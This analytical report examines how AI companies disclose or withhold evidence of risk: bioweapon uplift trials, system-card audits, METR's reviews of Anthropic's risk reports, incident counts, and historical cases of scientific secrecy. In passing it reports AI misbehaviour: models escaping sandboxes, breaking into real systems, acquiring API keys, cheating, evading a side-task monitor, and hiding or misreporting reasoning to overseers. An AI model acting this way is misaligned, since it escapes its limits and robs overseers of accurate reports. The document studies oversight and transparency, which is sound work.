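The multiple by which AI raises scores depends on the control group's score. If the internet-only group scores 0.37, even a perfect score with AI would be only 2.7 times as high. The two Anthropic trials of experts seem to show the effect shrinking when measured this way, because the score of 0.64 with AI is only 1.73 times 0.37. A company that reported only the multiple could make a stronger model look less helpful by choosing an easier task.

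The published laboratory trials cannot show a trend, because the pilot and the large trial both used models from 2025 and no large trial of 2026 models has been published. Companies release new models in much less time than the large trial took. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year.

### Whether the result affects publication

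Ordinary publication bias seems weak in this field. By mid-2026 researchers had published about eleven comparisons of people doing biology tasks with and without AI, only two of which found a statistically significant overall benefit. The political science articles that Briggs and colleagues examined showed the opposite pattern. Esvelt, who co-wrote both alarming papers from 2023, published a null result in 2025. In his trial, biologists with AI were slightly worse than those without it at predicting the consequences of an unfamiliar biological threat.

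A missing result can also be harmless. The trial whose result was missing from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was probably the one by Hong and colleagues, which the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund and which came out later in February 2026. A reader who took its absence as a sign of danger would have been wrong. A trial this expensive is also unlikely to go unpublished, whatever its result.

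It is less clear whether a very alarming laboratory result would have been published. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised it. Two of the funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. If 40% of the AI users had succeeded, as Hong and colleagues had planned for, attackers would have learned from the headline result alone that the method works. Nobody outside the project knows whether the board would still have authorised publication. A public promise before the trial to release the main result would have removed this doubt.

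Zhang and colleagues did publish an alarming result. They acknowledged it was an attention hazard, but argued that concealing it would hide a fast-changing risk and delay safeguards. They published overall scores and left out operational details. This shows that researchers can publish a worrying headline result in a way they consider safe enough. However, their decision was easier than it would have been for a laboratory study, because novices answering questions on a computer are less dangerous than novices succeeding in a laboratory.

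Critics of the early papers also complained that secrecy keeps alarming claims from being corrected. If researchers keep a chatbot's dangerous answers private, outsiders can't check whether a search engine would have found the same information. The reply is that outsiders can run a new trial without seeing those answers. RAND and OpenAI published such trials within about seven months of the first of the two papers.

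Private records can also make reassuring claims harder to correct. The paper on the laboratory trial came out in February 2026, and readers could not tell from the published figures that many AI users had used the wrong components. The correction, which made AI look more dangerous, took until November because it required the transcripts and notebooks.

### What system cards leave out

Companies also run written tests of chemical and biological knowledge, which are much cheaper than uplift trials. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti carried out the STREAM audit of the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published too little to audit.

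Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues assessed, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one of the three reports, including eight that were fully met. This count uses the best result from any report for each criterion, so it overstates how well each report did. For any single test, the Opus 4 report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No company gave an example question, a full account of how its testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or a clear statement of which results would have changed its conclusion. Example questions are especially important for private tests. Anthropic's report included a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons, but without an example, readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recalling facts.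 Companies can publish examples with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI had already done for its 2024 trial.

Some omissions made models look less capable. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, which were already available in published papers, and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

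The choice of test format can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their limit, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have wrongly concluded that virology skills had stopped improving.

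OpenAI disclosed which format it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so there is no sign that anyone was hiding the improvement. But the error misled readers in the same way as withholding an alarming result. Models continued to improve after o3, and in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the full test, beating every human expert who had taken it.

### Outside attestation

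The GPT-5.5 result comes from SecureBio, which had access to two versions of the model for a week before release, with OpenAI's biological content filters off. Its report gives scores, refusal rates and the views of three experts who spent about 22 hours questioning the model. Where the report quotes the model, it replaces the dangerous parts with labels in brackets, so readers can learn how capable the model is without learning how to use it for harm. SecureBio also reported a weakness in the safeguards. GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a task and then gave part of the answer anyway.

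In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues recommend a simpler arrangement, in which a developer omits sensitive details from its public report but shows them to an independent third party, such as a government safety institute. The report should then include an attestation, a statement from the third party that saw the details. In the audit, Reed and colleagues counted a missing detail as reported if the company said the detail was sensitive and provided an attestation. None of the three companies met any of the seven neglected criteria this way.

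Attestation works well for questions about methods. An outsider can confirm that a company used its best prompting techniques on a model and still keep those techniques secret. Attestation would be a poor substitute for the test score, because readers who know the testing was sound still don't know what the testers found. Its value also depends on how independent the outsider is and how much the company let them see.

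### What outsiders could judge about Claude Mythos 5.1

A careful reader can learn a lot from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 without special access. Anthropic already treated the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel weapon. In 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence and agreed that the model was unlikely to be able to replace these specialists.

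The reviewers could check whether some of the tests were fair. In one automated design task, human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours to use its tools and a limit of one million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times as many resources, based on what specialists are paid. Models often do better on hard tasks when they can use more tokens, so the model's score may have been too low.

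The reviewers could also see that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on expert judgement, possibly from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the help with chemical weapons. The public report did not let outsiders check these judgements or find out how the model would have scored with a larger budget. Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version to review for some other risks, such as the model acting autonomously, but it disclosed no such review for chemical and biological weapons.

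The reviewers' agreement is therefore weaker support for Anthropic's conclusion than it appears. If Anthropic had left out a worrying result, the reviewers would have read the same report and probably reached the same conclusion. They could check whether the published evidence supports the conclusion, but not whether that evidence is complete.

### Which way the published evidence leans

In written tests, the known reporting problems mostly make models look less capable than they are. Refusals are another example. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions in SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens, but on those it answered, it scored higher than GPT-5.5. If testers counted refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4 would score very low, and readers would wrongly conclude that it lacked the knowledge. An attacker who got past its safeguards would have the more capable model, though the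 comparison is uncertain because the questions Opus 4 answered may have been easier than the rest.

Public evidence can also overstate the risk when readers use written tests to predict what novices could do in a laboratory. In 2025, people with AI did far better than a control group on computer tasks, but the laboratory trial of the same generation of models found no significant difference in overall success.

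That laboratory result is out of date. The last session took place in August 2025, the paper appeared six months later, and the reanalysis nine months after that. By then, newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back. The delay makes the public evidence understate what current models can do, even though nobody withheld a result because it was dangerous.

The largest gap is in tests of experts. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested experts on written plans, but a 2026 literature search found no public trial of experts using AI in a laboratory. Experts have less to learn than novices, but they can ask better questions and notice bad advice, so they may be the first people whom AI helps to do something catastrophic. The published evidence therefore probably understates the worst case, mainly because researchers haven't run the most important trials or can't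 keep up with new models. Withholding results because they are hazardous may add to this error, but the public trials show no clear sign that it has kept an alarming main result from being published.

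## Company records compared with public reports

A few outsiders have read both the full and the public version of an AI company's risk assessment and published their views on the differences. Their accounts are the most direct evidence of how withholding affects the public record, because these reviewers could see what was missing. Most of the accounts come from METR, which reviewed three of Anthropic's assessments between October 2025 and May 2026. Two covered sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the third covered AI that automates research.

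### Four tests of a redaction

Anthropic gives two reasons for removing text from the public version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Either the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. The company showed METR the full text, and METR judged the redactions by four tests:

1. Scope: what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
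2. Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
3. Balance: whether the redactions strike a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether the missing text bears on any point where METR disagrees with the report.

The fourth test doesn't cover every redaction that would change a reader's conclusion. If a redacted passage supports a claim that METR accepts, METR has no disagreement to report, but an outsider who can't see the passage has less reason to accept the claim.

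The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had removed technical details of its data filtering and training methods, the differences between generations of its models, and the progress of some internal research. METR found these redactions relatively small and confirmed that the public version marks each one where it occurs, so readers can be fairly sure that Anthropic cut nothing else. METR accepted both of Anthropic's reasons for the redactions and thought that publishing the missing text would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done harm.

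Only two redactions were material: an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Both supported METR's agreement that the risk was low, so readers of the public report had slightly less evidence for that conclusion than METR did. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic noted in the public report that it had shared this information with the reviewers.

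The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), dealt with five redactions in the report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR accepted the labels with two corrections. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the public safety redaction also protected Anthropic's operational security.

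METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. METR wrote that the redacted information "did not have a large influence" on its conclusions.

These findings count against the suspicion that the blacked-out passages hide the worst news. They cover only one company, which volunteered for the review.

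### Information that was never in the report

METR learned more from its private correspondence with Anthropic than from the redacted passages. It asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report and recorded how several of the answers changed its assessment. It did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the answers.

| What Anthropic explained privately | Effect on METR's assessment |
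|---|---|
| How it checked whether training tasks reward power-seeking | Reduced a significant objection to a minor one |
| Why Opus 4.6 refuses to help with safety research less often than earlier models | Removed a minor objection |
| Whether the model's written reasoning mentions its cheating (it generally does) | Removed a minor objection |
| How far scale and training had changed since Opus 4.5 | Made Opus 4.5's good behaviour less reassuring |
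| Flaws in a test of whether the model can carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed | Slightly less worry about that score, slightly more about errors in other experiments |
| The model's tendency to acquire API keys (codes that give software access to a service) | Went on METR's list of clearly misaligned behaviour |

The answers to METR's questions were reassuring somewhat more often than alarming. A reader would expect the opposite if Anthropic were hiding its worst results. But METR asked about the weak points in Anthropic's argument, and a company has more reason to look for an answer that removes an objection than for one that confirms it. Answers to questions METR never asked might have been less reassuring.

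Anthropic also had the right to check METR's review before publication. Because of that check, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. This was one of the few subjects on which private information had made METR more cautious. METR says none of its main conclusions depended on the missing detail.

Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, a power that METR wants to remove from future agreements. But the company let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. Outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared, though they would not have known what was in it.

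A careful outsider could have raised two of METR's main objections using the published documents. The model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, and Anthropic's main evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

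Reviews like these also change what the public reads. A draft of METR's 2025 review listed 23 objections, but the published version listed 12 because Anthropic had fixed much of its own report in the meantime. After the 2026 review, Anthropic made revisions that led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends its review of the original.

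### A survey with one answer missing

In the clearest case of a public report being more reassuring than the company's records, the company redacted nothing. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. It relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to the report, none of the participants believed it could.

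METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at that result. Five of the 16 had originally given a more worrying answer. Three thought the replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. Four said the model did not meet the threshold. The fifth never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic counted this person as a no.

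The original five answers were already public in the Opus 4.6 system card, but METR learned of the missing answer only through private correspondence. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after Anthropic followed up, and one did not answer.

Even this result would be weak evidence that the risk is very low. The most reassuring answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an answer from someone who put the chance at 45% would have counted as evidence of safety. Employees also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which METR thought might have nudged them towards answers that made the model look weaker.

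METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the evidence in the original report alone. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating research. Further private information, such as examples of the model's mistakes, also pointed towards lower risk. The published evidence was therefore weaker than it looked, even though the conclusion was probably right. In its updated review, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the miscount, and nothing in either review suggests that the miscount was deliberate.

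### What reviewers cannot see

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. The report states that, except where noted, no company redacted additional information important to METR's conclusions, which is the broadest public assurance of its kind.

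METR lists several reasons not to rely too heavily on this assurance. Companies could redact anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to the risk. The companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it needs good relationships with the companies, which also give it access to their models. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment.

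Any company could also leave the exercise without METR announcing it, so the published report would look the same if a fifth company had taken part, received a damning private report and withdrawn. But the four companies had no right to approve the final text, so METR had more independence than in its reviews of Anthropic.

SecureBio has also reviewed an Anthropic risk report, and its account describes how an outside assessor could see all the non-public data behind a risk rating, ask follow-up questions, and then reach a public conclusion. Similar reviews of chemical and biological evidence would be especially useful, because fear of misuse should affect redactions there more than in a sabotage report. METR's findings about sabotage reports are little help in judging how much the chemical and biological redactions matter.

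All reviewers depend on what a company has written down and chosen to share. METR received only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees. A company's own records may also be incomplete. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic's automatic monitoring covered only about 10% of activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. If ten separate incidents occurred, the monitoring would have a 35% chance of missing them all, assuming it sampled sessions at random and detected every problem in the sessions it checked.

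Sometimes the company doesn't know about the problem either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between its models and roughly 50,000 contractors. The setting responsible also switched off the logging of suspicious conversations. Anthropic published its February risk report during this period, and the report did not consider the contractor platforms. A reviewer who read every document behind the report would probably have missed the problem.

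Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests of its safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still changed its verdict on the risk in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made other unknown failures more likely. The public record had understated the risk because nobody had noticed a fault, not because anyone had withheld a result.

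The August 2026 report that disclosed this failure also contains the best example of a redaction that a reviewer with access considered important. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft section omitted or over-redacted anything. After a 24-minute review, the model wrote that the section was candid and largely faithful. But it objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, and argued that the company could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic published the objection and called the model's criticisms fair.

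A Claude model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer of Anthropic, as the model's own output acknowledged. A language model asked to look for excessive redaction may also report some where none exists. Still, Anthropic's response suggests that the objection had some merit. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also points out that Anthropic's report describes only a "representative sample" of the company's safety failures. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of these reports, had not asked for one.

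### Nineteen published cases and tens of thousands of incidents

Counting incidents seems like a simpler way to measure what companies withhold. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Three weeks earlier, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If the total were 20,000, the 19 published cases would be about one in a thousand.

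That ratio doesn't measure concealment. The larger number covers more than one company and comes from unnamed sources. It includes tests in which researchers tried to make a model misbehave, as well as attempts that failed. According to Mills's sources, most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. Many of the investigations were unfinished, so the companies may not have known which incidents were worth reporting.

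Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments. Anthropic had designed these tasks so that the model could not complete them without escaping. Companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 200,000 of them were like these, a rate of 1.5% would produce 3,000 incidents. Someone who counted only individually published cases would treat all 3,000 as hidden, even though the public already knew about the behaviour from the rate Anthropic had published.

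The total also depends on whether one counts incidents or runs. In one of the four serious incidents that Anthropic has disclosed, the model attacked the same target in four separate runs, so the four incidents included seven runs in which a model broke into somebody else's systems.

Counting serious incidents in a known set of records is more informative. Anthropic (2026) searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, or about one for every 47,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

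Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is good, though inconclusive, evidence that Anthropic was not withholding hundreds of comparable break-ins. The first search had missed one of the four, and a search that catches only about half of such incidents could also find all four known ones. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a US congressional office, complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, tests and dates the original 141,006 runs covered. Without that information, outsiders can't tell what the rate of one in 47,000 applies to. Anthropic has since hired METR to investigate the incidents and will let employees share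 confidential information with METR.

### How long the public waits

Some incidents become public only months later. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had reviewed its agents' behaviour more slowly than it would have liked.

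A company can be slow to notice an incident or slow to report it. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January break-in, so it had nothing to disclose until then. The failure of its biological weapons filters went unnoticed for up to eleven months, and the company reported it in August, about four months after the gap closed in April. Only the time after a company discovers a problem can count as withholding, and the company uses some of that time to find out what happened.

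Both kinds of delay have the same effect on a reader's estimate of the current risk. If serious incidents double every four months and each becomes public three months after it happens, the latest public monthly figure will be about 59% of the true current one, even if companies eventually publish everything. Faster growth widens the gap, so if incidents doubled every two months, the public figure would be about 35% of the true one.

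### What staff say about unpublished research

Incident reports cover only part of what companies know. The companies' safety teams also do research, and current and former employees disagree about how much of it is published. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects their accounts. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work is unpublished and that the company should do more to release it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had published most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

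Both could be right, because they were describing different work. French-Owen mostly saw teams working on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. For example, if OpenAI completed 10 projects on existential risk and published 8, and completed 90 on practical problems and published 20, it would have published 80% of its research on existential risk but only 28% of its safety work overall.

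People who have worked at OpenAI disagree more directly about pressure from management. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao did not feel such pressure, but warned that colleagues attempting the same work might. A former policy researcher at the company said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. If that is typical, OpenAI filters out some alarming findings for reasons other than the risk of helping attackers.

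The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers gave a more favourable account of their employer. One said in 2023 that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially. The other said that researchers were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed the usefulness of a paper against the effort of writing it.

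These accounts come from people who were willing to talk, and dissatisfied employees may be more willing than satisfied ones. Current employees also have reasons to be polite about their company. Gao's statement is relatively persuasive because he gave his name and volunteered a reason to doubt that his experience was typical.

None of this testimony shows that the unpublished research is mostly alarming. Much of it may describe ways to make models safer, which a company might keep from competitors to gain an advantage. If so, the public would think AI systems were harder to control than they are. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this kind of withholding "safety hoarding" but suggests that ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time, probably explain most unpublished work.

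### Models that outsiders cannot use

The largest claimed gap between private and public knowledge comes from Mills, who reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. Mills cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, which is a lot for a news story, and some public evidence supports them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The companies' spokespeople did not dispute the gap in the replies Mills quotes, and Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

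The number of sources may make the evidence look stronger than it is. Colleagues hear the same stories, so two dozen accounts could be based on what a handful of people saw. Mills does not say how many of the sources had used the models or seen the test results. People who think companies should stop training new models have a reason to describe them as frightening, and people proud of their work have a reason to describe them as powerful. Someone who thought the latest model was a modest improvement would be less likely to contact a reporter.

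Outsiders have some test results for one unreleased model, Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and disclosed in its August report. It scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index of general capabilities, with a wide margin of error. The blogger thezvi estimates that gain at only about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

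thezvi considers the index misleadingly low and suspects that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal work. A reader of the blog replied that Anthropic's cautious description sounded more like a disappointing result. So even with published scores, outsiders could not agree whether the gap was one month or several releases. Mills was writing more than three months later, when the companies may have had stronger models, so the figures for Model 2 can't settle whether the sources were right in November.

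The sources in Mills's article say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had access to the unedited reasoning of all four companies' best internal models, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If the companies gave it the same access again, METR could test whether the newest models do this and how often.

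### How much of the gap comes from fear of misuse

Fear of misuse explains only a small part of the difference between private and public evidence in these cases. Anthropic cited public safety for one of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, and METR thought the other four protected commercial interests. Fear of misuse played no part in the missing survey answer or in Anthropic's failure for months to notice that its filters were off. The employees who described obstacles to publishing mostly mentioned competition, reputation and the effort of writing papers.

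Unreleased models are a partial exception. According to Mills's sources, companies are holding back some models because they can't make them safe enough for public use. Concern about misuse is a good reason to restrict access to a powerful model, but a weaker reason not to tell the public roughly how powerful it is. A company can withhold a model and still publish its test scores, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

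This evidence may understate the role of hazard norms for two reasons. First, it comes mainly from reports on sabotage and misbehaving agents, and most such findings are of little use to an attacker. Reviews of chemical and biological evidence might find a larger share of hazard-based redactions. Second, reviewers can count redactions only in documents they know about. If a company never told METR that a study existed, METR's statement about redactions would not cover it.

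The commercially sensitive passages that METR read were either unimportant or mildly reassuring, so a reader who assumed the worst about every redaction in these reports would have overestimated the risk. The more serious errors were in text that Anthropic had not redacted. The survey summary left out a missing answer, and the February report rated the risk from biological weapons without considering 50,000 contractors who were using the models without filters.

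## Withheld results that later became public

Most of what AI companies have withheld is still private, so outsiders cannot yet check their guesses about it. Some older secrets have come out, and people left records of what they believed in the meantime. Four well-known cases come from nuclear physics, cryptography, microbiology and AI. In these cases, secrecy made some dangers look smaller than they were, but it also prolonged false alarms.

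### Graphite and the German reactor

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard heard that scientists in Europe had discovered nuclear fission. He feared that publishing such work would help Germany build an atomic bomb. According to Physics Today (1976), he soon discussed this concern with scientists at Columbia University.

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Heavy water works well but was very scarce. Graphite was much easier to get, but it would work only if carbon, which it is made of, absorbed few enough neutrons. In April 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption at Columbia and got 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make graphite look promising. (Millibarns measure how likely an atom is to absorb a passing neutron.) Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi thought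 this was absurd and lost his temper, but George Pegram, who led the work at Columbia, sided with Szilard.

The German physicist Werner Heisenberg had predicted the same figure from theory. A colleague calculated that a graphite reactor could work only if carbon's neutron absorption was below 7.8 millibarns. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite from Siemens, the purest that German industry made in large quantities, and measured 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable unless the uranium was enriched. The German project concentrated on heavy water and never built a working reactor.

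Many popular histories treat the withholding of Fermi's graphite results as a triumph for secrecy, on the grounds that publication would have led Bothe to realise that his graphite was impure. According to a summary from EPJ, a family of physics journals, the belief that Bothe's error ended German work on graphite is still widespread. Heisenberg encouraged this belief after the war by blaming the error on air trapped between Bothe's graphite blocks.

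Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They translated 13 German documents, simulated Bothe's experiment and recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data.

| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite (Germany) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX graphite (US) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
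| Speer graphite (US) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT graphite (US, made for the first reactor) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | Germany: 7.5; US: 3.0, later 4.9 | 3.2 |

Bothe's avoidable mistake was using too low a value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi used the same value. The Siemens graphite was in fact worse than the American kinds, because about seven in every million of its atoms were boron. A boron atom absorbs neutrons roughly 240,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so the boron accounted for more than half of the absorption. Air gaps were not the problem. Even 1% of air would have raised the corrected figure for the Siemens graphite from 7.7 to 17.7.

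Bothe looked for impurities by burning the graphite and testing the ash, but much of the boron escaped as gas. Fermi tried the same test within two weeks of Bothe and was also surprised by how little boron he found, but neither group could learn from the other.

The German timeline is the best evidence against the popular story. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found the boron in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew the sample had been impure, but it still rejected graphite because it thought producing purer carbon was practically impossible. German manufacturers had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and the steel industry was short of coke of any kind. The Americans overcame the same impurity problem by finding unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and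 giving graphite production the highest wartime priority.

This makes it unlikely that publishing Fermi's figure would have given Germany a reactor, but publication might have corrected a mistaken belief. The error lasted until at least 1944, when an article by Bothe put the figure for pure carbon at 6.4 millibarns, twice the modern value. A German physicist who had seen an American result of 3.0 would have had more reason to search for cleaner graphite, as Szilard did when he pestered American manufacturers about boron. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account released in August 1945, disclosed that the Columbia group had by June 1940 judged graphite and uranium the most promising combination.

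The secret figure was also less reliable than the people who withheld it thought. Park and colleagues conclude that Fermi's 3.0 almost certainly came from errors in the design of his experiment, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. His figure was nearly correct by accident, and German readers would have had it if he had published in 1940.

### Flyorov's letter

In 1940 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing new on fission from the physicists who had been publishing on it in 1939. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union start its own project.

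Flyorov was right, and he had good grounds. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, so he knew roughly how many papers to expect. But many physicists had moved to other war work, such as radar, which could also have explained the missing papers.

Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a secret project probably existed, but not how far it had got or how many neutrons carbon absorbs. In April 1942 the Americans were still almost eight months from their first chain reaction. Moscow had other warnings besides his letter, because Soviet spies had been sending reports on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941.

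### A cipher that was stronger than it looked

In the early 1970s, IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for protecting commercial data. The US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, had advised IBM, and many people suspected that it had arranged for a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let it read other people's messages.

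The suspicion centred on the S-boxes, eight small tables central to the cipher. DES scrambles each 64-bit block in 16 rounds, and in each round every S-box replaces six bits with four. Outsiders could see the tables but did not know why IBM had chosen those entries.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) disclosed that the DES design team, which included Don Coppersmith, knew by 1974 of a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and chose the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design criteria secret because they would have revealed the method, which works against many ciphers, and so weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

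The attacker starts with two messages that differ in a known way. The cipher combines both with the same secret key, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. The attacker can therefore follow the difference between the messages from round to round without knowing the key. If an S-box usually turns a certain input difference into the same output difference, the attacker can guess the difference's likely path through the whole cipher. When a pair of encrypted messages fits that path, the attacker learns something about the key.

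IBM therefore required that, of the 32 possible pairs of inputs to an S-box with a given difference, no more than eight could lead to the same output difference. Each S-box along the path then makes the attacker's guess less likely to be right. With this and the other safeguards, the best published attack needed the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

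Outsiders rediscovered the method without IBM's help. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating it in 1988. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES at a conference in 1989 but kept the technique to himself, so the rediscovery was also secret for a while. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described how to break an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer. According to the encyclopaedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, the full 16-round DES resisted the attack much better than it would have with randomly chosen S-boxes. This was strong evidence that the designers had known about the attack, and it didn't depend on trusting IBM.

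The critics were wrong about the S-boxes for about 13 years, from the adoption of the standard to the rediscovery, but they had reason to distrust the NSA. According to the same article, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key is 256 times easier to find by brute force than a 64-bit one. Anyone could see this weakness, because the key length was public.

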